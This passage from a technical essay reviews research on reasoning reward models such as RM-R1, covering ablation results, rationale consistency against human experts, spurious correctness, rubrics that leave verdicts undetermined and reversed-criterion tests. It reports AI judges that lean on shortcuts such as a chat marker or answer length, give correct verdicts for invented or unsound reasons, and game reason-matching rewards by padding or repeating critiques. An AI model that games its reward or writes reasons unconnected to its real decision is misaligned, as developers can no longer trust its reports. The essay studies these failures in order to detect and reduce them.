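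The team left out magpie_ultra, which made up about 30 per cent of the Skywork collection and consisted mainly of mathematics and code. Its rejected responses consistently contained a special marker that opens a message in a chat transcript, which the chosen responses lacked. The rejected responses also tended to run over several turns, while the chosen ones had a single turn.

A judge could have got nearly every one of these pairs right by looking for the marker, while writing a page about logic and correctness each time. GRPO would have reinforced that page along with the verdict. A scalar reward model would have learned the same shortcut from the same data. In both cases the reward would not reveal the flaw, and the developers would have to find it by examining the data, as Chen and colleagues did. The pattern they caught was unusually crude, and a subtler one, such as phrasing that is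 more common in chosen responses, would be harder to spot.

### What each part adds

Chen and colleagues tested the base 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the versions with different prompts, and the full RM-R1 on RewardBench. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

| Version | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training as a judge | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
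| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| With the instruction to write a rubric | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| With sorting into chat and reasoning | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Full RM-R1, with distillation first | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

The RM-R1 paper concludes that reinforcement learning alone is not enough and that distillation and sorting are also essential, but its table supports a weaker claim. Reinforcement learning with a plain prompt accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, and the rubric instruction, the sorting step and distillation each added 0.6 or 0.7. Distillation's gain came almost entirely from ordinary chat, where it recovered most of the accuracy lost during reinforcement learning. It lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by 1.1 points.

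The order in which the parts are added affects how much each appears to contribute. In a separate test, distillation without reinforcement learning reached 89.0 on RewardBench, so either stage by itself produces more than half of the total gain. The last step in the table also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because the versions without distillation also received a reward for correct formatting.

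Differences of half a point may be partly chance. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge with GRPO under two reward schemes. One gave 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the other added a negative reward for wrong verdicts. In the standard GRPO formula, these schemes produce identical advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The two judges scored 85.7 and 85.4 on RewardBench, and 73.4 and 70.8 on RM-Bench. If *J1* used the standard formula, most of those gaps are variation between training runs, and RM-R1's 0.6-point gain from adding rubrics is not much larger than the 0.3-point gap on RewardBench.

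Distillation may have mattered more for stability. Chen and colleagues tracked the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model during reinforcement learning. Without distillation, its judgments grew steadily longer, and the reward dropped sharply near the end, which they suggest may be overfitting. With distillation, the judgments started long, got shorter and then lengthened again, while the reward rose smoothly. They interpret the growing length as the model learning to reason. Longer text went with higher reward during training, but length alone can't show which parts of the text the verdict depends on.

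The RM-R1 team also expected distillation to improve the rubrics, because small models trained only by reinforcement learning often fail to find good criteria for chat tasks. This is plausible, because a reward for verdicts contains no information about what makes a good rubric, but the team's only evidence is the sickle-cell comparison.

### The appendix's argument for reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues give a short mathematical argument for why RM-R1 needs the second stage even if imitation teaches the rubrics. They argue that imitation leaves shortcuts in place and reinforcement learning removes them.

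They consider two ways of judging. A robust rule always gives the correct verdict, and a shortcut, such as preferring the longer response, usually agrees with it. Let *δ* be the share of all cases in which the two disagree, and *ε* the share among the cases used for imitation. Developers normally keep only good examples for imitation, and the argument assumes that the shortcut fails more often among the bad ones they discard. If a fraction *α* of cases is kept, and *λ* is the rate of disagreement among the discarded cases, then

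$$\delta - \varepsilon = (1-\alpha)(\lambda - \varepsilon) > 0$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers keep 75 per cent of cases for the imitation data, and that the shortcut fails in 2 per cent of those cases and 22 per cent of the rest. It then fails in 7 per cent of all cases. Switching from the shortcut to the robust rule reduces errors on the imitation data by only 2 percentage points, so imitation training might easily fail to produce the switch. Under reinforcement learning on all cases, the same switch raises accuracy by 7 points, so the incentive to drop the shortcut is more than three times as strong.

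The algebra is correct, but its assumptions fit RM-R1 only loosely. Chen and colleagues had o3 rewrite the judgments that Claude got wrong instead of discarding those pairs, which put the hard cases back into the imitation data. The argument also requires cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong verdict. In magpie_ultra the marker almost always pointed to the right verdict, so reinforcement learning on those pairs would rarely have penalized the model for relying on it. Sampling seven judgments of the same pair doesn't help, because all seven are graded against the same label.

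The proof has a further limit that matters more for faithfulness, because it defines a way of judging as simply a function from a case to a verdict. The robust rule is "unique" in the sense that any other optimal rule gives the same verdicts. Two judges that always choose the correct response are therefore equally good under this argument, even if one writes down its real reasons and the other invents them.

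### Other judges trained on verdicts

Several related models also learn from a reward for correct verdicts, with differences in what they write and in what the training adds.

DeepSeek-GRM writes principles, then critiques, and then a score from 1 to 10 for each response, so it can judge one response or many, whereas RM-R1 always needs two. When there are several responses, the reward is +1 if the best one gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. Writing principles seems to help DeepSeek-GRM more than rubrics help RM-R1, since removing them lowered its average from 69.9 to 67.5. Liu and colleagues also trained a second model to pick out good principles and critiques. Accuracy improved when DeepSeek-GRM judged each case 32 times and the second model kept the more promising half of the judgments. But the second model's training labels recorded only whether the scores had put the right response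 first, so it too learned to recognise text that accompanies correct verdicts.

J1 is trained without human labels. For most of its 22,000 pairs, a language model wrote the worse response by answering a distorted version of the user's request. For the mathematics pairs, the worse response has the wrong final answer. The default prompt doesn't ask for a rubric, yet the trained model often writes criteria and a reference answer. One version gets a reward only if it judges a pair correctly in both orders, which directly penalises reliance on position. At 8 billion parameters, this raised position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 42.0 to 45.4 per cent, although 26 per cent of verdicts still flipped when the responses were swapped. Whitehouse and colleagues got higher accuracy, 57.7 per cent, from a version that scores one response at a time, so order cannot affect its scores. It gave tied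 scores in 8 per cent of pairs.

*ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses no stronger teacher and no answers shown in advance. A reasoning model first learns from verdicts alone, skipping any pair on which its sampled judgments are all right or all wrong. It then writes many judgments, and the developers keep one correct judgment per question for imitation. They choose the one with the highest score, which is the average probability the model gave to its reasoning tokens multiplied by the average probability it gave to its answer tokens. A last round of reinforcement learning uses only pairs that the model sometimes gets wrong. The probability score does grade the text of the rationale, but it favours text the model was likely to produce, so a familiar rationalisation could score as well as a real analysis.

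The branch-and-rethink model in *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) judges in two turns. In the first, it picks a few criteria from a fixed list of nine and notes possible problems. In the second, it rereads the responses with those problems in mind. It loses 10 points for a wrong verdict and 100 for a badly formatted judgment. When Jiao and colleagues removed the format penalty, the model learned to skip its reasoning and output only the answer. They also tried rewarding the first turn separately, but they had no correct answer to grade it against, and the reward was too noisy to train on. RM-R1 kept writing rubrics without a format penalty, perhaps because distillation had already trained it to write them. The format penalty ensures that branch-and-rethink writes out its reasoning, but it doesn't test whether the reasons are true.

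## Do the reasons match those of human experts?

RM-R1's training rewards correct verdicts regardless of the rationale, so good verdicts may come with poor reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare models' reasons with those human experts gave for the same choices, as part of RationaleRM, a project of Alibaba's Qwen team. They measure rationale consistency, the share of the experts' reasons that a model's rationale recovers. The experts' reasons come from HelpSteer3-Preference, whose annotators justified each choice in writing.

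### Turning explanations into a score

Annotators' comments mix specific criticisms with vague praise, and three people often make the same point in different words. Wang and colleagues took 250 pairs from each of four domains (general conversation, code, science and technology, and multilingual tasks). They had GPT-5 split the comments on each pair into atomic reasons, which are separate, specific points with evidence in the responses. They kept only pairs with three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.4. They read 93 of the lists and found them true to the original comments.

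In one pair, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. Response 1 suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized", and explains that this would have been a metaphor. Response 2 describes Howe's career and says that no sources support the story. From three annotators' comments, GPT-5 extracted three criticisms of response 1: it has no evidence for the "mesmerized" remark, it never directly denies the hypnosis claim, and its discussion of metaphor is irrelevant. GPT-5 discarded a comment that response 2 was "less subjective" because the comment was itself a subjective opinion. It also discarded a note that Hurd's first name was Douglas, which seemed irrelevant. Its instructions were to keep only problems, so the lists contain almost no praise.

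The model under test then judges the same pair. It lists five reasons, the most important first, and gives its verdict. A second language model compares the two lists and scores each match between 0 and 1. A reason that makes the same point with the same evidence gets 1, one that covers part of it gets 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and a general remark that a response is illogical, with no indication of where, gets 0. Each of the model's reasons can count towards only one human reason, which stops a broad remark from earning credit several times. Rationale consistency over *N* pairs is

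$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|R_h^{(k)}|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

Here |*R*ₕ| is the number of human reasons for a pair, *s*ᵢⱼ is how well human reason *i* matches model reason *j*, and *π* assigns model reasons to human reasons, using each reason at most once. If experts gave four reasons and the model's best matches score 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, the pair contributes 1.75/4, or about 0.44.

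The formula measures recall, so a sound reason that no annotator mentioned doesn't affect the score, except by taking up one of the five places. On a pair with seven human reasons, a model can score at most 5/7, or about 0.71.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A user asked for powerful advertisements for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress. The request included a "count limit 100". Response A offered four slogans with hashtags. Response B offered three, under a heading that gave their length as fewer than 100 characters. The experts preferred B, as did OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini, but the two models gave very different reasons.

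| Experts' reason | In o3's list | In o3-mini's list |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Yes | No |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the advertisements | No | No |
| A goes over 100 characters | Yes | No |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Yes | No |

o3 therefore scored 75 per cent and o3-mini scored zero. o3-mini praised B's emoji, its labels for each option and its heading about the character limit. It criticised A for not mentioning the limit, when the real question was whether A had kept to it.

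The character counts support the experts, since three of A's four slogans run over 100 characters. All four would fit without their hashtags, though, and the user might have meant 100 words, in which case A's total of about 65 was fine. A judge who read the request that way would have had a good reason to leave out the third point, but would have lost a quarter of the marks for it. But o3-mini also missed that A never names the product, which this reading doesn't excuse.

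Wang and colleagues ran the test on 19 language models released over the previous year. Models with more accurate verdicts generally recovered more of the human reasons, but models with similar accuracy sometimes differed widely. o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower than o3's, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 for rationale consistency.

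That figure sounds worse than it is, because a judge can identify the decisive fault in a response and still miss three lesser ones. Annotators also miss faults, and the list of reasons extracted from their comments can omit ones they noticed. In the Thatcher pair, GPT-5 as a judge gave all three listed reasons. It also objected that response 1 had turned to Geoffrey Howe and overlooked Douglas Hurd, another of Thatcher's ministers. One annotator had noticed the same confusion, but this fair objection matched nothing on the list because GPT-5 had discarded the annotator's comment when it extracted the reasons.

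The scores don't depend much on which language model does the matching. Wang and colleagues compared a Qwen model with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and the two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.983). This shows the matching is repeatable, but both models followed the same instructions and could make the same mistakes.

A second check used new annotators and a new domain, creative writing. Three people compared each of 350 pairs, and the team kept the 207 on which they agreed. Models ranked similarly to the first benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.85. GPT-5 had extracted the reasons in the first benchmark and was among its top scorers, so its role may have given it an advantage. The second check eases that worry because Gemini 3 Flash cleaned up the annotators' comments instead.

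### RM-R1's reasons

The figures for RM-R1 itself come from two related studies. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, looked only at correct verdicts and asked how often the rationale missed the point. They call this spurious correctness:

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts whose rationale misses the decisive reasons}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}$$

In their example, a user froze during a presentation, and one response is sympathetic while the other is a clinical note on public-speaking anxiety. A judge that chooses the sympathetic response because it has a bulleted list reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. Such spurious correctness was common on HelpSteer3 in specialised reward models, including RM-R1. The last column gives the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons were right.

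| Judge | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness | Verdict and reasons both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen-Instruct | 75.1% | 32.9% | 50.4% |
| RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek's model | 73.2% | 50.7% | 36.1% |
| RRM-32B, another reasoning reward model | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |

The two RM-R1 models score within two points of each other on verdicts, but the DeepSeek variant gives unsound reasons far more often. Unlike the Qwen variant's, its printed prompt has no instruction to write a rubric. That instruction added little to accuracy, so its main benefit may be better reasons. The comparison can't establish this, because the Qwen variant was also trained to imitate judgments by Claude and o3, and the two variants were built from different models.

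Gemini 3 Pro's low figure deserves less weight because the model also wrote the reference explanations and decided which rationales matched them. For HelpSteer3, it based the explanations on human annotators' comments. For two other benchmarks, where its spurious correctness was under 2 per cent, it received only the correct verdict and had to explain it, much as o3 did for RM-R1's training data. Lai and colleagues compared 53 of its matching decisions on HelpSteer3 with human decisions and found close agreement (an F1 score of 0.90), but this check did not cover the explanations themselves.

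They also consider the objection that a pair can have several valid explanations, but they think this matters little in practice because strong models such as GPT-5 rarely fail the test. However, another strong model wrote the reference, so the agreement may partly reflect habits that language models share.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), known as RM-NLHF, compared critiques with the human comments more directly. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 built on DeepSeek's model gave flawed critiques with 44 per cent of its correct verdicts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so with 34 per cent. RM-R1's Qwen variants learned to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments, but the RM-R1 team had checked only the verdicts. If Claude's rationales were about as weak on the training pairs, the Qwen variants imitated many unsound reasons in their first stage of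 training.

The same study tested models on mathematics problems, where a correct answer very rarely came with an invalid solution.

### How reasons change when training rewards only verdicts

Wang and colleagues also trained judges with two different rewards, keeping everything else the same. One was the outcome-only reward used in RM-R1's second stage. The other multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, so a judgment needed both a good verdict and good reasons to earn a high reward. Lai and colleagues ran a similar comparison, as did Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *RightDiff*, whose judge lists the differences between two responses before it writes a rubric. All the results below are for HelpSteer3 pairs, except the creative-writing row.

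| Study | Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome-only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Rationale consistency (higher is better) | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Wang and colleagues | The same, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B model | Spurious correctness (lower is better) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B model | Spurious correctness | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
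| *RightDiff* | Reference evidence recovered (higher is better) | 68.3% | 54.1% | 79.6% |

Outcome-only training made the reasons worse in four of the five rows, while the accuracy of the verdicts held steady or improved. In Lai and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but spurious correctness also rose by seven points. The exception was their 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3, where neither figure changed much.

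The *RightDiff* result is the most relevant to RM-R1 because the training followed the same order. The model first imitated a much stronger model's judgments and then was trained with reinforcement learning on verdicts. Accuracy rose slightly, from 74.5 to 75.1 per cent, but the model lost a fifth of the evidence it had previously recovered. RM-R1's second stage may likewise have undone some of what its first stage taught. However, a language model reconstructed the reference evidence from the human annotations, so the recall figures partly measure agreement with that model.

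Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 check individual reasons for seven kinds of flaw. The most striking change was in one-sided praise, which describes the merits of one response without comparing it with the other. It rose from 17.8 to 62.0 per cent of reasons under outcome-only training and fell to 0.05 per cent with the combined reward. Comments on style alone and unverifiable claims also became more common under outcome-only training. The team suggests that the model often picks a winner first and then praises it.

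However, some of the fall in rationale consistency may come from a change in wording. The human lists consist of criticisms, so a judge that switches from "B leaves out a section" to "A has every section" may lose credit for the same observation.

This seems to have happened in one of the team's published examples, which concerns a list of fighting moves for a video-game character, Valencia Inferno. The experts had three complaints about response B: it called the setting "streets of anger" instead of "streets of rage", its formatting was inconsistent, and it lacked a section on unique abilities. After outcome-only training, the judge praised A for including all the required sections and said B misspelled the character's name as "Valcia". Both points are true and relevant, but the judge scored zero.

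In the other printed case, the judge trained only on verdicts did give bad reasons. A user had a tool for converting old Python code and wanted it to stop adding certain imports. Response A recommended an option that doesn't exist, and the judge praised A for using the correct option. The untrained judge made the same mistake, and only the judge trained with the combined reward caught A's error.

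Wording is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Lai and colleagues' reference explanations cover strengths as well as weaknesses, and their larger model still got worse. An explanation that only praises A is also less useful to a developer, because it leaves out what B got wrong.

The RM-NLHF study found a similar contrast in vocabulary. The judge rewarded only for outcomes used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, and more often used words such as "comprehensive" and "clear". The judge also rewarded for matching human critiques used 4,436, and more often wrote "incorrect" or "unusable".

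### Rewarding the reasons as well

The combined reward in RationaleRM gives more credit for putting the experts' reasons near the top of the list. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is zero. If it is right, the reward is the average precision of the list:

$$R = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k}P@k\cdot\mathbb{I}(k)$$

*P@k* is the share of the first *k* reasons that match a human reason, and 𝕀(*k*) is 1 if the *k*th reason is a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge lists five, with matches in first, second and fourth place. The reward is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4, or about 0.69. If the same three matches come last, the reward is (0.33 + 0.5 + 0.6)/4, or about 0.36. Unlike rationale consistency, this reward falls when the judge lists a sound reason that no annotator mentioned before one that an annotator did mention.

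The combined reward also separates better lists from worse ones when every sampled verdict is right. Outcome-only training teaches the model nothing in that case.

The combined reward improved verdicts as well as reasons. For the larger of two Qwen models, accuracy on JudgeBench was 82.0 per cent with the combined reward and 75.7 with the verdict reward alone. On RM-Bench it was 87.1 and 84.9. Wang and colleagues then used each judge to train a language model and tested the results on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult requests. On creative writing, the model trained with the combined judge scored 69.1 per cent and the one trained with the verdict-only judge 62.0. The starting model had scored 41.1, so most of the gain came even with the verdict-only judge. On the other hard prompts the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, a difference that could be chance.

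These gains come with extra human input. A preference label records only which response won, while a list of four reasons also identifies which features of the responses matter. A judge trained with those lists might well become more accurate even if its written reasons had no influence on its verdicts.

An outside test found less benefit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained two other models with the RationaleRM reward and compared them with outcome-only versions on seven benchmarks. The smaller model averaged 65.9 per cent with either reward, while the larger one averaged 66.6 per cent with the RationaleRM reward and 67.4 per cent with the outcome-only reward. However, the outcome-only versions trained on all 60,000 pairs, and only 12,000 of those had the human comments that the RationaleRM reward needs. Roughly matching the outcome-only versions with a fifth of the data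 is a respectable result, but the shortage of written comments limits the method.

To get round this shortage, the RM-NLHF team trained a second model to predict how well a critique would match human comments, and used its predictions to reward critiques on pairs that had no human comments. Removing all rewards for critiques, both the predicted ones and those based on real human comments, lowered the average of seven benchmark scores from 63.4 to 61.6 per cent. (The paper reports 64.8 for the first average, but its individual scores give 63.4.) *Judging the Justification* (2026) assesses whether the reasons support the verdict, without comparing them to a reference.

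A judge can also game any reward for matching reasons. When the RM-NLHF team rewarded recall, the judge wrote far too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. After the team switched to a measure that penalised irrelevant points, long training runs led the judge to repeat the same critique, so they had to tell the matching model to look for repetition first.

Lai and colleagues give the strongest evidence that unsound reasons are a warning sign in practice. RRM-32B and an ordinary Qwen3-14B had nearly equal verdict accuracy on three benchmarks, but RRM-32B's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 59 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. A chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B as its reward model kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose. Across the small set of judges they tested, the chatbots' final performance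 correlated at 0.95 with the share of pairs on which verdict and reasons were both right, and at only 0.37 with verdict accuracy alone.

The correlation is imprecise because it comes from so few judges, several of which were versions of the same model. It also doesn't show that the poor reasons caused the damage. A judge that relies on shallow features might both write shallow reasons and reward a chatbot for shallow improvements. But a developer choosing between two equally accurate judges would have good grounds to prefer the one with sounder reasons.

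### Agreement is not faithfulness

Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that behaves well during training because it has worked out that doing so will let it pursue a different goal later. Their experiments don't test for a hidden goal or an intention to mislead, so when o3-mini praised the emoji in an advertisement, it may just have judged the advertisement badly.

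They also infer from the written reasons how the models reached their verdicts. o3-mini wrote about emoji and headings, so they conclude that it relied on them. They also say that after outcome-only training, the model stops checking the evidence and uses signals that are easier to detect. These conclusions assume that the written reasons are faithful, which is in doubt. Perhaps o3-mini did choose B for its emoji, in which case its reasons were bad but faithful. Or perhaps it chose B because A never named the product, and wrote about emoji anyway. It would score zero in both cases, so the score can't show whether its reasons were faithful.

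High scores are just as ambiguous, because the length-biased judge in the Berlin Wall example would receive the full combined reward whenever the longer answer happened to be right.

In text classification experiments, explanations that agree with people's have not always been faithful. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that the words human annotators marked as important could fail tests of faithfulness. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), researchers hid the words that people or models had picked out and measured how far a model's confidence in its answer fell. The models' choices were sometimes more faithful than the human ones.

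The accuracy gains from the combined reward, including six points on JudgeBench, are indirect evidence that reasons and verdicts are connected, because rewarding better reasons would be unlikely to improve verdicts if the two were wholly separate. But the human lists could have taught the model to notice factual errors and broken instructions as it read the responses, which would improve both its verdicts and its reasons without making one depend on the other.

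In another experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded only the model's reasons, not its verdicts. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, which suggests that the two can be only weakly connected.

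## Does the verdict follow from the stated rubric?

A reader can check the logic of a judgment without knowing what caused it. If the rubric and the evaluation favour A but the verdict is B, the judgment is faulty. Sometimes, though, the rubric doesn't determine a winner, so neither verdict follows from it.

### Rubrics that leave the winner open

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give a small example. The question is whether 66 or 11 is larger, and the rubric lists five criteria without weights. Both responses answer 66, use the required format and include a required word. Response A also includes both of the required supporting facts, but runs over a nine-word limit. Response B keeps to the limit but leaves out one of the facts. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the three shared criteria cancel out:

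$$\text{A's lead} = w_{\text{completeness}} - w_{\text{concision}}$$

A wins by 0.10 if completeness gets 25 per cent of the weight and concision gets 15 per cent, but B wins by 0.10 if those two weights are swapped. The rubric permits both weightings, so neither verdict follows from it, even though nobody could dispute the score on any criterion.

More generally, let *x* be the list of A's leads on the separate criteria, with a negative number wherever B is ahead, and let *W* be the set of weightings that the rubric permits. The rubric supports a verdict for A only if

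$$\min_{w \in W} \; w^\top x > 0$$

and a verdict for B only if the maximum is below zero. If the rubric had ranked completeness above concision, every permitted weighting would have favoured A. A judge that picks a winner without such support, and doesn't state the extra assumption it needed, commits what Pan and colleagues call silent value completion. The term describes the written judgment and implies nothing about the model's intentions.

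Conflicts between criteria are fairly common. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In 10.2 per cent of the pairs, the annotators preferred different responses on different criteria. RM-R1 must still choose A or B in such cases. The percentages it writes beside its criteria make the trade-off explicit, but nothing forces the verdict to follow from them.

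### How often judges choose anyway

Pan and colleagues built a test called TradeoffBench from 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as additions and unit conversions, where a program could check every criterion. In the main version, the judges saw a list of which answer was ahead on each criterion instead of the answers themselves, along with a rule for choosing a verdict. An answer won if it was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. If each answer was ahead on something, the judge had to say "underdetermined". Judges could not weight or prioritize criteria, or decide by majority vote.

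Six open-weight models, running without extended reasoning, applied the rule perfectly to the 2,855 pairs that had a clear winner or an exact tie. On the 1,345 conflicts, they often picked a winner anyway. Mistral-Small-24B did so in 9 per cent of conflicts and GLM-4-9B in 81 per cent.

Many of these choices depended on the order of the responses. When Pan and colleagues swapped A and B, the six models together picked the same response in both orders only 577 times, and every time it was the response ahead on more criteria. The models had fallen back on the majority vote that the rule banned. In conflicts like the 66-and-11 pair, where each response is ahead on the same number of criteria, no model picked the same response in both orders.

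Extended reasoning nearly removed the problem. In a related test of three models with reasoning switched on, only 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts broke the rule. RM-R1 also reasons at length, so the high failure rates are probably weak evidence about how it behaves. But the tested models had an explicit rule to follow, and most rubrics don't include one.

Pan and colleagues therefore gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol the actual answers for 200 conflicts, each shown in both orders, for 400 presentations in total. With the explicit rule, it never picked a winner. Without a rule for trade-offs, it picked one in 176 presentations, although its own criterion-by-criterion assessment showed a conflict every time. In 119 of these, or 29.8 per cent of all 400, it didn't state the assumption that decided the verdict. The output format also changed between the two conditions, so the missing rule may not account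 for the whole difference. On ordinary chatbot responses, the same model stated its assumption more often, in 29 of the 36 cases where it chose a winner despite a conflict.

### A valid verdict can still be the wrong one

The ordinary chatbot responses came from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave an overall preference. In a second experiment, without a language model, Pan and colleagues applied the same strict rule to the human scores in MultiPref on the three criteria and compared the result with one rater's overall choice.

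When the rule used that rater's own scores, it disagreed with the rater's choice in 16 of 2,707 comparisons, or 0.6 per cent. When it used the average scores of the other three raters, it disagreed in 780, or 28.8 per cent. Using a single other rater's scores gave a similar gap, so averaging didn't cause it. The rule and the overall choices were the same in both conditions, so all the extra disagreement came from differences in how people scored the same responses.

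People may be less logical than the 0.6 per cent suggests. The same person gave the criterion scores and the overall preference, so someone who already liked A could have scored it higher on every criterion. The 28.8 per cent is more instructive for anyone who uses a written rubric to check a judge. Two people can agree on the criteria, apply them without error and still choose different winners, because they disagree about which response is more helpful or truthful.

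Language models showed the same pattern. Pan and colleagues took 23 MultiPref pairs on which all four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, and gave four reasoning models the explicit rule. GPT-6.1 Sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. Yet all four models' verdicts always followed from the criterion scores they had reported. When a model picked a winner, it had applied the rule correctly to scores that didn't show the conflict the raters had found.

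Writing down a trade-off doesn't guarantee agreement either. In HUMAINE, another set of human judgments, the strict rule disagreed with people's overall choices in 0.9 per cent of the cases it decided. Pan and colleagues then assumed that each of the four criteria carries between 20 and 40 per cent of the weight. This settled 756 more comparisons, but 3.9 per cent of those results disagreed with people's overall choices.

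### Reversing the criterion

A judge might also have a clear criterion and not apply it. The most striking evidence is the reversed-criterion test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, which reports two low rates of verdicts flipping when the criterion was reversed. Both rates are for one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on responses written by Gemma and LLaMA.

The conversations came from HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which clinicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. The judge had to decide whether a response met one criterion. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them manually but give no error rate. The full results look less damning than the flip rates alone.

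| Judge's verdicts on the criterion and its reversal | Gemma's responses | LLaMA's responses |
|---|---|---|
| One met, the other not | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Neither met | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Both met | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Suppose a criterion is "advises the patient to see a doctor within a day", and its reversal is "advises the patient not to see a doctor within a day". A response that never mentions seeing a doctor meets neither, so a judge should mark both as unmet. Only a strict negation, such as "does not advise the patient to see a doctor within a day", has to flip the verdict. If many of the reversals Mistral wrote were not strict negations, a large share of the judge's apparent failures were correct verdicts. The judge rarely marked both versions as met, which would be an error.

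A companion test, whose result is harder to explain away, kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral write one response meant to meet it and another meant to violate it. The judge told them apart correctly in 37.7 per cent of 493 pairs. In 17.8 per cent it reversed them, passing the response meant to fail and failing the one meant to pass. Some of these errors may be Mistral's, since a model of that size could easily miss a clinician's point when writing the responses. The judge may also have been too weak for the task.

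The same researchers trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of a criterion, without the response. Its balanced accuracy was 80 to 88 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Most responses fail a demanding criterion and pass an easy one, so a classifier could predict the verdicts of a perfect judge in much the same way. The high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the responses hardly mattered to the verdicts.

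Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran a cleaner reversal. They left the criteria alone and turned the scale upside down, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". No model had to rewrite anything, and the correct response to the change is exact. On a five-point scale, a judge that gave a response the score *s* before should now give it 6 − *s*. Judges also vary when they repeat the same task, so Kim and colleagues ran the original version twice and subtracted:

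$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

Each *A* is the share of scores that match exactly, after converting the reversed ones back. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B matched its earlier scores 97.7 per cent of the time on a plain repeat and 80.8 per cent after the reversal, a loss of about 17 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 86.2 per cent of the time on a plain repeat and 81.9 per cent after the reversal, a loss of about 4 points. Agreement was lower after the reversal in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

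So the numbering influences the judges when it shouldn't. But a judge that ignored the descriptions and kept giving its usual numbers would have matched only on the middle score of 3. These two judges matched around 80 per cent of the time, which means they mostly followed the descriptions.

### When bad rubrics mislead

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) found in *C2* that bad rubrics do a good deal of harm, which would not happen if judges ignored rubrics. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges much as in RM-R1's second stage, using GRPO with separate rewards for the correct verdict and the correct format. Each judge's base model, the version before this training, wrote rubrics with a short explanation and a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Kawabata and Sugawara then added these rubrics to the trained judge's prompt and tested the judge on the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench.

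Most rubrics barely changed the judge's confidence in the correct answer. To find out whether the judges were ignoring the rubrics, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five per question and had GPT-5 grade each from 1 to 5. They kept 300 questions with at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one bad one (1 or 2).

| Rubric given to the judge | Accuracy, Tulu3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
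| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

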